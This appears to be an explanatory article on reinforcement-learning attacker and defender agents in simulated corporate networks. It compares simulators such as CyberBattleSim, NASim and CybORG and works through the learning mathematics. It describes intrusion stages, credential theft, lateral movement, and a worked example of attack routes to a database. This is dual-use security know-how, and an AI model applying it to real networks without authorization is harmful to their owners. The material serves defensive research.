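# Reinforcement learning agents in simulated enterprise networks as a way to discover unknown cyberattacks

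## Why researchers look for attacks in simulated networks

Since the late 2010s, researchers in universities, companies and defence laboratories have been building simplified software models of corporate computer networks and letting programs practise inside them. One program plays an intruder, another may play the defender, and either can improve by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. The large government programmes fund this work because they want automatic defence. Researchers also hope that a program that learns to break in without copying recorded break-ins might find a route through a network that nobody has documented, early enough for the owner to close it.

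### The limit of labelled data

Engineers typically teach a machine to detect intrusions by recording network traffic, labeling each connection as harmless or as an attack, and training a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier learns the attacks in that recorded traffic. *Outside the Closed World* (Sommer and Paxson, 2010) gives the classic statement of the problem with this approach. Machine learning works best at finding things that resemble earlier examples, but an intrusion detector must also find attacks unlike any it has seen.

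Detectors still perform much worse on kinds of attack they were not trained on. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) trained four detectors on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of labelled network traffic, and set each to raise a false alarm on about 1 percent of harmless connections. The detectors caught at least 99.9 percent of new samples from attack families they had trained on. Zaro then retrained them with one family left out at a time and tested them on that family. The average detection rate fell to 76.2 percent for the best model, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), and to 22.8 percent for the worst, a transformer neural network.

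Those averages depend heavily on which attacks remained in the training data. All four models caught distributed denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines, without having seen one, plausibly because ordinary denial-of-service floods were still among the examples. Every model except the random forest missed most of the unseen password-guessing attacks, and the random forest missed more than two in five. On a second dataset, the tree-based models did better, at 83.3 and 71.0 percent, while a small convolutional network again missed most unseen attacks. Zaro found a loss in every comparison, though its size varied by model and dataset.

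One way around the problem is to learn only what harmless traffic looks like and raise an alarm at anything unusual. *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that such anomaly detectors hold up against new attacks but flag far too much harmless traffic. Limiting false alarms, however, means missing more attacks. In Zaro's figures, two anomaly detectors held to the 1 percent false-alarm budget caught on average 10.5 and 4.6 percent of the attacks.

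Another way is to create "new" attacks by altering old ones. Zaro planned to do this but changed course when the approach failed a sanity check. The four detectors still caught between 90.9 and 99.7 percent of moderately altered attacks, but they missed most of the attacks in several families that were new to them. Altered attacks stay close to the originals, so anyone who wants to anticipate unknown attacks needs a source of examples other than variations on recorded ones.

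A simulated attacker is one candidate, since it has no record to imitate and has to find its own way in. However, it produces a sequence of moves, such as "scan this machine, then sign in to that one", whereas Zaro's detectors use statistics about connections, like packet sizes and timings. A simulated attack can show a defender an open route, but it does not by itself supply the traffic needed to train a detector.

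### How an intrusion unfolds

A typical intrusion into a company begins with a foothold, the first machine the attacker controls, perhaps because an employee opened a malicious attachment. The foothold is rarely the attacker's target, so the attacker checks which other machines respond and which services those machines run. They also search the foothold for credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens used to sign in to a machine or service. The attacker then uses a credential or a software weakness to take control of a second machine, and then a third. Security specialists call this spread within a network lateral movement. On some machines the attacker starts with an ordinary user's rights and has to find a way to gain an administrator's. Finally, the attacker copies data out, or encrypts or erases it. The whole sequence from foothold to target is an attack path.

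Professional testers follow similar stages when a company hires them to break in. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz, 2018) describes their work as a loop in which they gather information, exploit a weakness, and start again from the new position until they compromise the target. Researchers also use the stages as a shared vocabulary. *Crossing the Cyber Divide* (Saika, Du and Piplai, 2026), which aimed to move attacking agents from one simulator to another, sorted every simulator's actions into five categories: network discovery, service discovery, exploitation, post-exploitation and exfiltration (the removal of data).

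The early stages of an attack deserve attention because the last one can be very quick. A 2023 report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute gives an example. On the eve of the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Russia launched HermeticWiper, a program that disables computers by deleting the software they need to start up. Defenders around the world analysed it within hours, but the attackers were already inside the networks, and the program was still disabling Ukrainian machines at least a month later.

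### Learning by trial and error

Long before researchers applied reinforcement learning to finding attack paths, they used attack graphs. An attack graph shows the states a network can be in, with an arrow wherever a known exploit leads from one state to another. A search program then looks for a chain of arrows that ends at the target. Schwartz saw two drawbacks. Building the graph requires complete knowledge of every machine's configuration, which no real attacker has, and somebody must build it by hand for each network. Later planning methods allowed for incomplete knowledge, but some became too slow beyond a single machine, and others needed the success probability of every exploit in advance.

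Reinforcement learning needs only a way to describe the situation, a set of moves and a score, all supplied by a designer. A program, called the agent, tries moves and learns which ones raise its score. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 25 specialists to explain how the general theory applies to network security.

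The state is the full condition of the network at one moment, meaning which machines exist, what runs on them, and who controls each. At every step the agent picks an action, such as scanning a machine or trying a credential. The simulator works out the new state and returns an observation, which is what the agent can see, and a reward, a number that scores the step. In Schwartz's simulator, an attacker's reward depends on the value of the machines it captures. Hicks and colleagues give the example of a defender that receives −2 when the attacker captures a machine, −1 for the disruption of restoring one, and +0.1 for leaving the network alone. The agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. An episode is one run of the simulation, which ends after a fixed number of steps or when one side has won.

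During training the agent adjusts its policy to raise the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k \, r_{t+k+1}$$

Here $r_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 100 on the next step counts in full, and the same reward ten steps later counts for about 35. An attacking agent has to look ahead because many steps of an intrusion earn nothing on their own. A scan, for example, is useful only if it later helps the agent break into a machine.

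Chess players can see the whole board, but neither an attacker nor a defender can see a whole network. An attacker starts out seeing little beyond the foothold, and a defender sees alerts and logs rather than the intruder's actual position. Hicks and colleagues point out that a single workstation's disk can hold a terabyte of state, far more than any learning algorithm could take in. This condition, in which an agent sees only what it has discovered, is called partial observability. It makes learning harder because two quite different networks can look the same from the foothold but require different next moves.

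Hicks and colleagues consider reinforcement learning particularly useful for security work because attackers often exploit the assumptions people made when designing a system, and the agents learn from interaction alone, without relying on prior human knowledge. That is a fair description of the policy an agent learns, but people still decide which actions are available, set the rewards and write the rules of the simulated network. Schwartz recommended reinforcement learning because software and exploits change too fast for anyone to maintain an accurate model of what each action will do. Yet an agent needs an enormous number of attempts, and no company will let it make them on a working network, so it practises in a simulator. Someone still has to model what each action will do in order to write the simulator's rules.

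The field names its agents by colour, a convention taken from military and industrial exercises. A red agent is the simulated attacker, a blue agent the simulated defender, and green agents are the simulated ordinary users. Without green agents, a blue agent can learn to protect the network by making it useless to the people who work on it. *Automated Cyber Defence* (Vyas, Hannay and colleagues, 2023) defines the red agent's job as making the blue agent robust against "known vulnerabilities and exploits", a much more modest goal than finding unknown attacks. Many red agents do not learn at all. Hicks and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly settled on one version of the problem, in which a blue agent learns to defend against adversaries with a fixed strategy.

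Researchers train agents in simulators or emulators. A simulator is a program that computes the effects of actions from rules, without running real software on a network. An emulator is a test network of virtual machines or containers that runs real software and tools. Training in a simulator takes far fewer resources, but Hicks and colleagues warn that agents can learn simulator artefacts, which are behaviours that earn reward only because of a bug or simplification in the simulator. An agent that does this may score very well in training but act unpredictably on a real network.

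### The simulators and the programmes behind them

Schwartz's project was an undergraduate honours thesis at the University of Queensland, submitted in November 2018 and published in 2019. Its software became known as NASim, the network attack simulator. Schwartz knew of no earlier use of reinforcement learning for automated penetration testing. His agents found the best attack paths through a range of small simulated networks when given the network's layout and a list of available scans and exploits. He wrote that the algorithms would not scale to truly large networks.

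Researchers at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group described another simulator, CybORG, in 2020, and Microsoft released the code of its own in April 2021. Microsoft's *CyberBattleSim* page describes the toolkit as an experimental research project that uses a "high-level abstraction" of networks and security concepts. FARLAND, from the research organisation MITRE and the US National Security Agency, appeared the same year. According to *A Red Teaming Framework for Evaluating Robustness of AI-enabled Security Orchestration* (2026), FARLAND trains only blue agents, whereas CybORG supports both red and blue agents and pairs a fast simulation with an emulation on real virtual machines. CSET attributes the burst of activity partly to DeepMind's victories in Go and chess and partly to OpenAI's open "gym" format, which had standardised the connection between an agent and its training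 environment.

The CAGE challenges, a public competition, also use CybORG. A working group of the defence-science partnership between Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States organises them. The Defence Science and Technology Group received 4 entries for the first challenge, which opened in August 2021, and 20 for the second, which ran from April to July 2022. The third followed in September 2022. The fourth, in February 2024, had several blue agents defend one simulated enterprise network together. Contestants submit defenders, so the competition measures the quality of an attack only indirectly, by how much difficulty it causes those defenders.

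The two largest government programmes also put defence first. In October 2022, DARPA (2022), the Pentagon's research agency, announced CASTLE (Cyber Agents for Security Testing and Learning Environments). It asked for a toolkit that would set up realistic networks and train agents to defend them against advanced persistent threats, skilled intruders who stay inside a network for a long time. DARPA included attack as a means to that end. It wanted open-source software to help defenders anticipate the weaknesses an intruder might exploit, along with public datasets that would outlast the programme. By September 2024, according to DARPA (2024), CASTLE had become part of a joint research effort with the British and Canadian defence ministries.

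Few results are public. In January 2026, DARPA's *CASTLE* page still described aims and promised datasets but reported no findings. The contractors have published more. *DARPA CASTLE*, a page about the project by the researcher Vardhan, lists a four-year, $6.89 million grant led by Vanderbilt University, a 2024 paper on learning to defend realistic network layouts, and a 2025 paper on a testbed for industrial networks. A status report published on SoS-VO, a website for security researchers, mentions an emulated version of the second CAGE challenge that Vanderbilt built under CASTLE. The reporting team used it to analyse how the CybORG simulator differs from a network of real software, which helps in judging any attack that an agent finds in CybORG.

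Britain's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD) programme has reported more. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory funded it from March 2022 to March 2025, and the engineering consultancy Frazer-Nash led the research on defence concepts. Frazer-Nash's *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) reports over 100 tasks and more than £20 million of research. ARCD researchers had simulators with different levels of detail. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) describes YAWNING-TITAN as an abstract simulator that treats the network as a graph, and PrimAITE as a more realistic one, with green agents and attack techniques closer to real ones.

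According to the newsletter, by early 2025 one team was moving agents trained in PrimAITE to PalisAIDE, a full cyber range of virtual machines, and another had put learning defenders into a stand-in for the control system of a Royal Navy ship. The laboratory also had a red agent trained by reinforcement learning and connected to an emulator. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) calls the programme's demonstration on a military industrial control system a world first, but this is a contractor's account of its own work, and it gives no success rates and lists no newly found attack among the achievements. In July 2025, Frazer-Nash's *New contract award to extend UK Defence Cyber research* (2025) announced a two-year successor that concentrates on giving human defenders a better picture of what is happening on their networks.

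The emphasis on defense is partly deliberate. In 2023, CSET left open whether training good defensive (blue) agents requires attacking (red) agents that also learn. It urged researchers to look for ways to limit what the attacking agents can do without weakening the defenders, and to tightly control the spread of the technology.

In October 2026, Saika and colleagues were still working with two early simulators, NASim and CyberBattleSim, alongside NetSecGame and CyberWheel. They write that results from different simulators are not comparable and that an agent built for one cannot simply run in another, because each simulator has its own machine descriptions, observations and list of actions.

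## How a simulator represents machines, weaknesses and credentials

CyberBattleSim is a good simulator to examine because its code is public and, unlike NASim and NetSecGame, it represents credentials as separate objects. The simulation starts after the break-in, when the red agent already controls one machine, and covers only the spread from there. A designer specifies every machine, weakness and password in advance, so the format of those entries limits which attacks an agent can find.

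### Machines and weaknesses

CyberBattleSim represents a network as a graph. Each node is normally a machine, with a set of properties and a numerical value for how much it is worth to an attacker. In Microsoft's example, a database server is worth more than a test machine. Properties are labels such as "Windows", "SQLServer" or "Win10Patched". A node also lists the services that accept connections, the credentials each service accepts, and firewall rules for incoming and outgoing traffic.

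A node can also represent something smaller than a machine. *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley, 2021) uses ToyCTF, a practice network that comes with the simulator. In ToyCTF, a code repository and a directory on a website are separate nodes. The website itself appears as two nodes, one for the site and one for the site under a more privileged user account named "monitor", so the simulator represents gaining that account's rights much like capturing another machine.

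Microsoft defines a weakness by a precondition, a success probability and an outcome. The precondition is a true-or-false formula over the properties of a machine. A designer could write, for instance:

$$\text{Windows} \;\wedge\; \text{file-sharing flaw} \;\wedge\; \neg\,\text{patched}$$

This formula is true of any Windows machine that has the flaw and lacks the patch. The designer can attach a weakness to a single machine or define it once for the whole network. A weakness defined for the whole network is active on every machine for which its formula is true.

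Exploiting a weakness can have five kinds of outcome: the agent obtains a credential, learns that another machine exists, learns some of a machine's properties, takes ownership of a machine, or gains higher privileges on one it already owns. Weaknesses include careless habits as well as software bugs, and the network description lists both in the same format. For example, a password left in the history of a code project is one entry, as is a flaw in remote sign-in software.

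When the agent attacks, the simulator checks the attack's conditions, determines whether the attempt succeeds, and updates its record of what the agent has discovered and controls. No exploit code runs. Microsoft considers this a safeguard because nobody can apply a trained agent directly to a real network.

Wasted moves make the built-in networks difficult more than bad luck does. In one of Microsoft's sample networks, Linux and Windows machines alternate in a chain, and each machine holds the password to the next. An agent loses 1 point for the move that reveals the password and 10 or 100 points for traps that reveal nothing. The operating system determines which moves are traps, so it helps to check that first. The sample gives every weakness a point deduction and an outcome, but no success probability. *Continuous CyberBattleSim* (2026) introduces a later extension in which chance plays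 a larger part. According to C-CyberBattleSim's *Scenario Generation*, its networks include exploits that sometimes fail, services that are down, and a probability of discovering neighbouring machines.

The red agent has three kinds of action, and Microsoft's *graph wrapper*, a file in the simulator's code, lists what the agent must specify for each. For a local attack, it specifies a machine and a weakness on it. For a remote attack, it specifies a source machine, a target machine and a weakness on the target. For a connection, it specifies a source, a target, a port (the channel on which a service listens) and a credential. The agent can act only from machines it owns.

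Most combinations of these choices are invalid, such as connecting with a credential the agent has not yet found. Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, report that an invalid action crashed the original simulator. This ruled out many standard learning programs, which pick actions without knowing the rules in advance. The team wrote an outer layer that catches invalid actions and can penalize the agent for them.

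The agent sees each property of a discovered node as 1 (present), −1 (absent) or 0 (unknown). Kunz and colleagues divide the observation into two parts. One part holds the results of the last step, such as newly discovered machines and whether a lateral move succeeded. The other holds what the agent has gathered over the episode, including every machine and credential it has found.

*Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) describes CyberBattleSim as a simulator built around the attacker, with no defender that adapts. The original release includes a defender, but it only reinstalls machines at random, which evicts the attacker from any that were compromised.

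### How an agent finds and uses a credential

In Microsoft's sample network, a credential consists of a machine, a port on that machine, and a string of characters that serves as the password. The agent gets a credential when it carries out an attack that leaks one. The simulator then adds it to the agent's cache, a numbered list that isn't tied to any one machine. In the graph wrapper's version of the observation, the agent sees, for example, that credential 1 belongs to port 5 of a certain machine, but it doesn't see the password.

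Microsoft noted in 2021 that learning agents have trouble storing and retrieving credentials because they typically have no internal memory. With the credential cache in its observation, an agent can use a password 500 steps after finding it without having to recall where it came from.

The agent uses a credential by connecting to a target machine. Walter and colleagues write that this requires a port that matches a running service, a credential that matches the target, and a target the agent has already discovered. They write that the agent can connect from any location, which under Microsoft's rules means any machine it already owns. Firewall rules can still block the connection, but if it succeeds, the agent owns the target.

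This is a crude model of signing in, but it captures the order of events. An agent must find a password before using it, and a password found on an unimportant machine can open an important one. Password reuse is also possible to some extent, because a connection specifies the target and the credential separately, and a service checks the password against its own list. If a designer gives two machines the same password, an agent that finds it for one should be able to open the other, even though the cache does not mention the second machine. A simulated network can therefore contain routes that its designer did not plan.

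The three parts leave out several things that decide whether a stolen password works in a real company. They include no expiry date, so the agent can use the password at any time, and no second factor, such as a code from the owner's phone, so the password alone is enough. Both omissions make the simulated network easier to break into than the real one, so an agent may report a route that a real sign-in page would block.

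Other omissions exclude routes that exist in real networks. Companies usually grant access to groups of users, and a member of an administrators' group may be able to sign in to hundreds of machines. Microsoft's sample has no groups, so a designer has to copy the accepted credential into the list for each machine. If they forget one, an attack that would work on the real machine will fail in the simulation. The sample also leaves out logged-in sessions. On a real machine, an intruder can sometimes act through the session of a person who has already signed in, without learning the password.

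Microsoft's developers knew about part of this gap. A comment in the graph wrapper's code describes a plan to add users and credentials as nodes, with links to record which user has signed in to which machine with which credential. Until somebody adds these nodes and links, a designer can imitate a user account with an extra node, as ToyCTF does for "monitor", but this makes the graph larger.

### Two routes to a database

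A network of four machines is enough to show how a simulator connects machines, weaknesses and credentials. The red agent owns a laptop at the start, and its goal is to reach a database. A connection string, which appears in the table below, is a line of text that a program uses to sign in to a database.

| Machine | Value | What it holds | How the red agent can take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop | 0 | Credential for the file server | The agent owns it at the start |
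| File server | 10 | Connection string for the database | Connection with the laptop's credential |
| Web server | 20 | Connection string for the database | Remote attack that succeeds half the time |
| Database | 100 | Nothing further | Connection with the string, from either server |

Only the two servers can reach the database. The firewall rules in Microsoft's sample name a port and a permission but no source machine, so a rule on the database cannot block only the laptop. The designer would instead block outgoing database traffic on the laptop. The example also assumes that the agent knows from the start that the web server exists, since it can attack only what it has discovered.

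The route through the file server takes four actions:

1. A local attack on the laptop reads the cache. The outcome is a leaked credential, which also tells the agent that the file server exists.
2. A connection from the laptop to the file server, with that credential, gives the agent ownership of the file server.
3. A local attack on the file server reveals the connection string, and with it the database.
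4. A connection from the file server to the database, with the string, gives the agent ownership of the database.

In the last step, the agent has to pick the right source machine. The agent has the string in its cache, so it can try to connect from the laptop, but the laptop's firewall rule will block the attempt.

The route through the web server has fewer steps but depends on chance:

1. A remote attack from the laptop on the web server gives the agent ownership if it succeeds. If it fails, the agent can try again.
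2. A local attack on the web server reveals the connection string and the database.
3. A connection from the web server to the database gives the agent ownership of the database.

With a success probability of one half, the average number of attempts at the first step is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} k \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k = 2,$$

so this route also takes four actions on average. It takes three actions half the time, four a quarter of the time, and five or more in the remaining quarter. The agent ends up with machines worth 120 by this route and 110 by the other, before any costs.

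The calculation treats attempts as independent, each with the same chance of success. This is convenient in a simulator but doubtful on a real server, where an attack that fails once may fail every time because the cause remains.

Routes can also be mixed. An agent that reads the string on the file server and later captures the web server can open the database from either machine, because the cache belongs to the agent. Nobody has to write that route down, since it follows from the entries for the four machines.

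Even this small network offers many wrong moves. With two local weaknesses, one remote weakness, two ports and two credentials, and leaving out attacks by a machine on itself, the number of possible actions is

$$4 \times 2 \;+\; 4 \times 3 \times 1 \;+\; 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 \;=\; 68.$$

The two routes in the lists above use seven of them.

### How other simulators would represent the same network

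NASim cannot represent the credential. NASim's *Actions* lists six types of action: an exploit, a privilege escalation, and scans for services, operating systems, processes and neighbouring machines. Each has a cost, a success probability and a required level of access, but none takes a password. To build the four-machine network in NASim, a designer would have to model each sign-in as an exploit that always works. The route through the file server would then shrink from four actions to two, because the agent would no longer need to search the laptop or the file server. It would still have to capture one of the servers to get past the firewall, but it would not have to find the connection string.

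NASim is more precise in other respects. Its machines sit in subnets, which are smaller networks inside the larger one, and a firewall between two subnets permits particular services in each direction. A machine can also refuse connections from particular sources. NASim's *Understanding Scenarios* gives an example in which one server blocks remote sign-in from two named user machines. Microsoft's port-and-permission format could not express this rule directly.

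NASim's *Sim-to-Real Gap Considerations* explains that the agent also knows the network address of every machine from the beginning, even when the designer has switched on partial observability. This keeps the action list at a fixed size, which suits a neural network with a fixed number of outputs. However, the agent gets no practice at discovering addresses, which a real intruder has to do.

NetSecGame makes the agent discover what is in the network. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (Ondřej, Shin and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents of its state as known networks, known machines, controlled machines, known services, known data and known firewall blocks. The state has no entry for credentials. A connection string could appear only as an item of data, which the agent can only copy out of the network. But NetSecGame does cover data theft from start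 to finish. In the paper's scenario, an episode succeeds only when the agent has found the right server, taken control of it and sent the data to a machine on the internet.

CybORG records the most about each machine. In the version that *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) describes, an observation can include a machine's network interfaces, sessions, users, operating system and running processes, and the state tracks the creation and deletion of individual files. Every action has preconditions and effects. *CybORG++* (2024) lists the open ports of each machine in a small enterprise network, the exploits that work against them, and the decoy services that a defender can set up to mislead an attacker.

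The red agent handles only some of that detail. In the CAGE Challenge, the *Exploit Remote Service* action specifies a target address and the session from which to attack, and a separate component selects an exploit that fits the target. If the exploit works, the agent gets an ordinary user's access. The agent therefore learns where to attack and in what order, while fixed rules can choose the exploit. Password guessing is one of the available exploits, so CybORG can represent a weak password without a separate credential for the agent to find and keep.

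CybORG also runs simultaneous sessions for red, blue and green agents, each with its own actions and partial view of the network (*An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence*, 2025).

| | CyberBattleSim | NASim | NetSecGame | CybORG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Properties, value, services | Address, operating system, services, processes, value | Address, services, data | Operating system, ports, users, processes, files, sessions |
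| Weakness | Formula over properties, success probability, outcome | Service or process with a matching exploit, success probability, cost | Service that the agent can exploit | Exploit with preconditions and effects |
| Credential | Object with a machine, a port and a password | None | None | Password guessing as one of the exploits |
| Red agent's moves | Local attack, remote attack, connection | Four kinds of scan, exploit, privilege escalation | Scan network, find services, find data, exploit service, copy data out | Actions on one machine, against another machine, or against a subnet |
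| Firewall | On each machine, by port | Between subnets by service, and on single machines | Between subnets, by pairs of machines | Scenario fixes which machines can connect across subnets |
| What the red agent knows at first | The foothold | Every machine's address | Only what it has discovered | A partial view |

These differences change what counts as an attack path. In CyberBattleSim, a path can include finding a forgotten password. In NASim, it is a chain of exploits, and in NetSecGame, it ends only when data has left the network. If an agent finds no path in one simulator, the same network may still have one in another.

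### How large the problem becomes

Ondřej and colleagues estimated the size of one NetSecGame scenario. It has two subnets of five machines each and an outside machine that receives the stolen data, which makes 11 machines. There are also 4 networks, 13 services, 5 items of data and 20 pairs of machines between which a firewall could block traffic. At any moment a machine is unknown to the agent, known to it or under its control, and everything else is either known or unknown. The number of states is therefore about

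$$|S| \approx 3^{H} \cdot 2^{K} = 3^{11} \cdot 2^{42} \approx 7.8 \times 10^{17},$$

where $H$ is the number of machines and $K$ is the number of services, data items, networks and firewall pairs added together.

This count is too high because it includes combinations that cannot occur, such as a known service on an unknown machine. The firewall pairs alone multiply the total by $2^{20}$, or about a million. But even a much smaller number of states would be too many for an agent to learn by trying them all. At 126,000 states a second, the best speed Schwartz measured in NASim, an agent would need almost 200,000 years to visit each of the $7.8 \times 10^{17}$ states once. The agent therefore has to learn from a tiny sample of states and treat similar ones alike.

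The list of actions is far shorter. With $N$ machines, $M$ networks, $S$ services and $D$ items of data, Ondřej and colleagues count

$$|A| = NM + 2N^2 + NS + N^2D = 44 + 242 + 143 + 605 = 1{,}034.$$

The first term covers scans of a network from each machine. The second covers searches for services and searches for data, each with a source and a target. The third covers exploits, and the last covers copying an item of data from one machine to another. More than half of the list consists of ways to copy data between machines, most of which are useless until the agent has found some data. The agent can use only a fraction of the list at any step, and the authors assume between 10 and 100 valid actions per state.

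In CyberBattleSim, credentials multiply the number of possible actions. The graph wrapper has default limits of 22 machines and 22 credentials, and its documentation lists 8 ports. This allows $22 \times 22 \times 8 \times 22 = 85{,}184$ connections, counting every combination of source, target, port and credential, compared with 968 remote attacks and 110 local ones. Microsoft said the large number of actions is a particular challenge for reinforcement learning in this field, compared with video games or robot control.

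The numbers of states and actions in the other simulators grow in similar ways. Schwartz found that the number of states in NASim rises roughly as $3^{|E||M|}$, where $|E|$ is the number of exploitable services and $|M|$ the number of machines. The base is 3 because the agent may know that a service is present on a machine, know that it is absent, or not know. Ten machines and ten services already give about $5 \times 10^{47}$ states. For CybORG, *Deep hierarchical reinforcement agents for automated penetration testing* (2021) counts $m\,p(p-1)$ actions by one machine against another, $n\,p\,q$ by a machine against a subnet, and $o\,p$ on a single machine. Here $p$ is the number of machines, $q$ is the number of subnets, and $m$, $n$ and $o$ are the numbers of action types in the three groups. Doubling the number of machines roughly quadruples the number of actions by one machine against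 another.

The difficulty of the agent's task also depends on how the simulator presents this information. Ondřej and colleagues point out that CyberBattleSim has just as many underlying combinations as other simulators but typically condenses them into a few dozen numbers, some of which reveal facts about the whole network that a NetSecGame agent would have to discover. According to C-CyberBattleSim's *DRL Agent Spaces*, the original simulator lists the machines one after another in a long row of numbers, padded to a maximum size, so listing the same machines in a different order gives the agent a different observation of an identical network. C-CyberBattleSim, which extends the original, avoids this problem by compressing the visible graph into a summary of fixed length.

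### What each simplification gains and loses

Speed is the main reason to simplify. In 2018, Schwartz timed NASim on a single core of a laptop. It ran about 126,000 actions a second with 10 machines and 30 services, and about 17,000 a second with 480 machines and 10 services. He also ran real tools between two virtual machines, which completed about 4 scans a second, or one exploit every three to five seconds. At these rates, a million actions would take about a minute in his slowest simulated network. On the virtual machines, a million scans would take nearly three days and a million exploits more than a month.

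Much of that speed comes from replacing each exploit with a probability of success, so the simulator has no software to start and no reply to wait for. But somebody has to supply the probability, and it is rarely measured. By default, Schwartz's network generator draws from three values, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, according to how a public scoring system rated the complexity of the ten most common exploits of 2017. Such numbers can affect which route a trained agent prefers. In the four-machine network, a success probability of 0.8 instead of 0.5 would make the web server the quicker way in, at 3.25 actions on average, while a probability of 0.2 would raise the average for that route to seven.

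NASim's designers generally make the state smaller by including only the services and processes for which the attacker has an exploit. The agent therefore never has to work out whether a service is worth attacking, a task that takes up much of a human tester's time. The simulator also cannot reveal an attack through a service that everyone considered harmless.

In Schwartz's original version, one scan always returned a complete and correct list of a machine's exploitable services, though he acknowledged that a real tester may need several more targeted scans. The NASim agent can't see firewall rules and has to infer them from exploits that fail. Exploits can also fail by chance, so the agent may need several attempts to tell whether a route is blocked.

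The simulator does not model network traffic. Microsoft considered traffic unnecessary for studying how a network's layout affects lateral movement, though it called the omission a significant limitation. Leaving traffic out makes the simulator quicker and easier to set up, but it cannot show whether an attack would have looked suspicious to anyone monitoring the network. The designer has to represent any risk of detection as a penalty on an action.

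Some researchers try to keep both speed and detail. *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (2026) describes a simulator, inspired by NASim and CybORG, that runs at two levels. An agent completes a whole "quest" in one action at the higher level, but must carry out the individual tasks at the lower level. C-CyberBattleSim adds detail to Microsoft's original design. It sorts weaknesses by the goals in ATT&CK, MITRE's public catalogue of attacker behaviour, using a program that reads their descriptions. C-CyberBattleSim's *MITRE ATT&CK Tactics Classification* lists five such goals in the original, including lateral movement and access to credentials, and 11 in the extension. The additions include data theft, evasion of defences and persistence, meaning ways to stay in a network after the first break-in.

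## How an attacking agent learns

At the start of training, an attacking agent chooses its actions almost at random. It then repeats the cycle of observation, action and reward thousands or millions of times, adjusting its policy as it goes. The designer sets most of the details of this cycle, and some of them, especially the reward, determine which attack the agent learns.

### One pass through the training loop

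A neural network accepts only numbers, so the simulator has to turn what the agent sees into numbers. Simon, Libin and Mees (2025), in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability*, used one row per machine. The row holds the machine's address, its operating system, services and processes, the agent's level of access, and flags for whether the agent has discovered the machine, can reach it and has broken into it. An extra row shows whether the last action succeeded and, if it failed, what kind of error occurred.

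The policy network turns these numbers into a score $z_a$ for every action $a$ on the list. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities,

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{z_a}}{\sum_b e^{z_b}},$$

and the agent draws its next action from them. Early in training the scores are nearly equal, so the agent tries a bit of everything.

At any given moment, the agent cannot take many of the actions on its list, so designers often add a mask, a filter that removes invalid actions before the agent chooses. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that have equal scores, and therefore a probability of 0.25 each. If the third action is invalid, the mask replaces its score with a huge negative number, and the probabilities of the other three rise to 0.33 each. The mask also changes the learning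 step, which no longer adjusts the invalid action's score.

In the four-machine network from the previous section, the list has 68 actions. At the start the agent owns only the laptop, knows of only the web server and holds no credentials, so it has three possible moves, two local attacks on the laptop and one remote attack on the web server. An agent that picked at random from the full list would follow the four-step credential route without a wrong move about once in 21 million tries ($68^4$). If a mask allows only machines the agent owns as sources, machines it has discovered as targets, and credentials it has found, the agent has 3, 8, 16 and 34 options at the four steps, which improves the odds to one in 13,056.

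The designer has to build the mask from what the agent has discovered. A mask built from the full state of the network would rule out attacks on machines that lack the relevant weakness, which would reveal facts the agent should have to learn by scanning.

After the agent chooses an action, the simulator computes the result and returns a reward and a new observation. The learning algorithm then updates the policy, and the methods differ most in how they do this.

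### Q-learning, deep Q-networks and PPO

Q-learning estimates a number $Q(s,a)$ for each pair of situation and action. It is the discounted return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and chooses as well as possible from then on. After every step the algorithm makes a fresh estimate $y$, which adds the reward $r$ the agent has just received to the discounted value of the best action $b$ available in the new situation $s'$:

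$$y = r + \gamma \max_b Q(s',b)$$

As Zennaro and Erdődi (2020), in *Modeling Penetration Testing with Reinforcement Learning Using Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, explain, the algorithm then moves its old estimate by a step of size $\alpha$. The result is a weighted average of the old estimate and the fresh one:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q_{\text{old}}(s,a) + \alpha\,y$$

Suppose every estimate for the four-machine network starts at zero, each action costs 1, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The first time the agent connects from the file server to the database, it earns 100 − 1 = 99 and the episode ends. The estimate for that connection moves a tenth of the way to 99, which makes it 9.9. The search of the file server just before it has earned only its cost, so its estimate is −0.1. In the next episode, the same search leads to a situation with an action worth 9.9, and its estimate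 rises to

$$0.9 \times (-0.1) + 0.1\,(-1 + 0.9 \times 9.9) \approx 0.7.$$

The value of reaching the database spreads back along the attack path one step per episode, which is one reason long paths take longer to learn.

The agent also has to keep trying actions that look poor, or it will settle on the first route that works. In his 2018 experiments, Schwartz used a common rule in which the agent acts at random with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. He started $\varepsilon$ at 1 and let it decay to 0.05.

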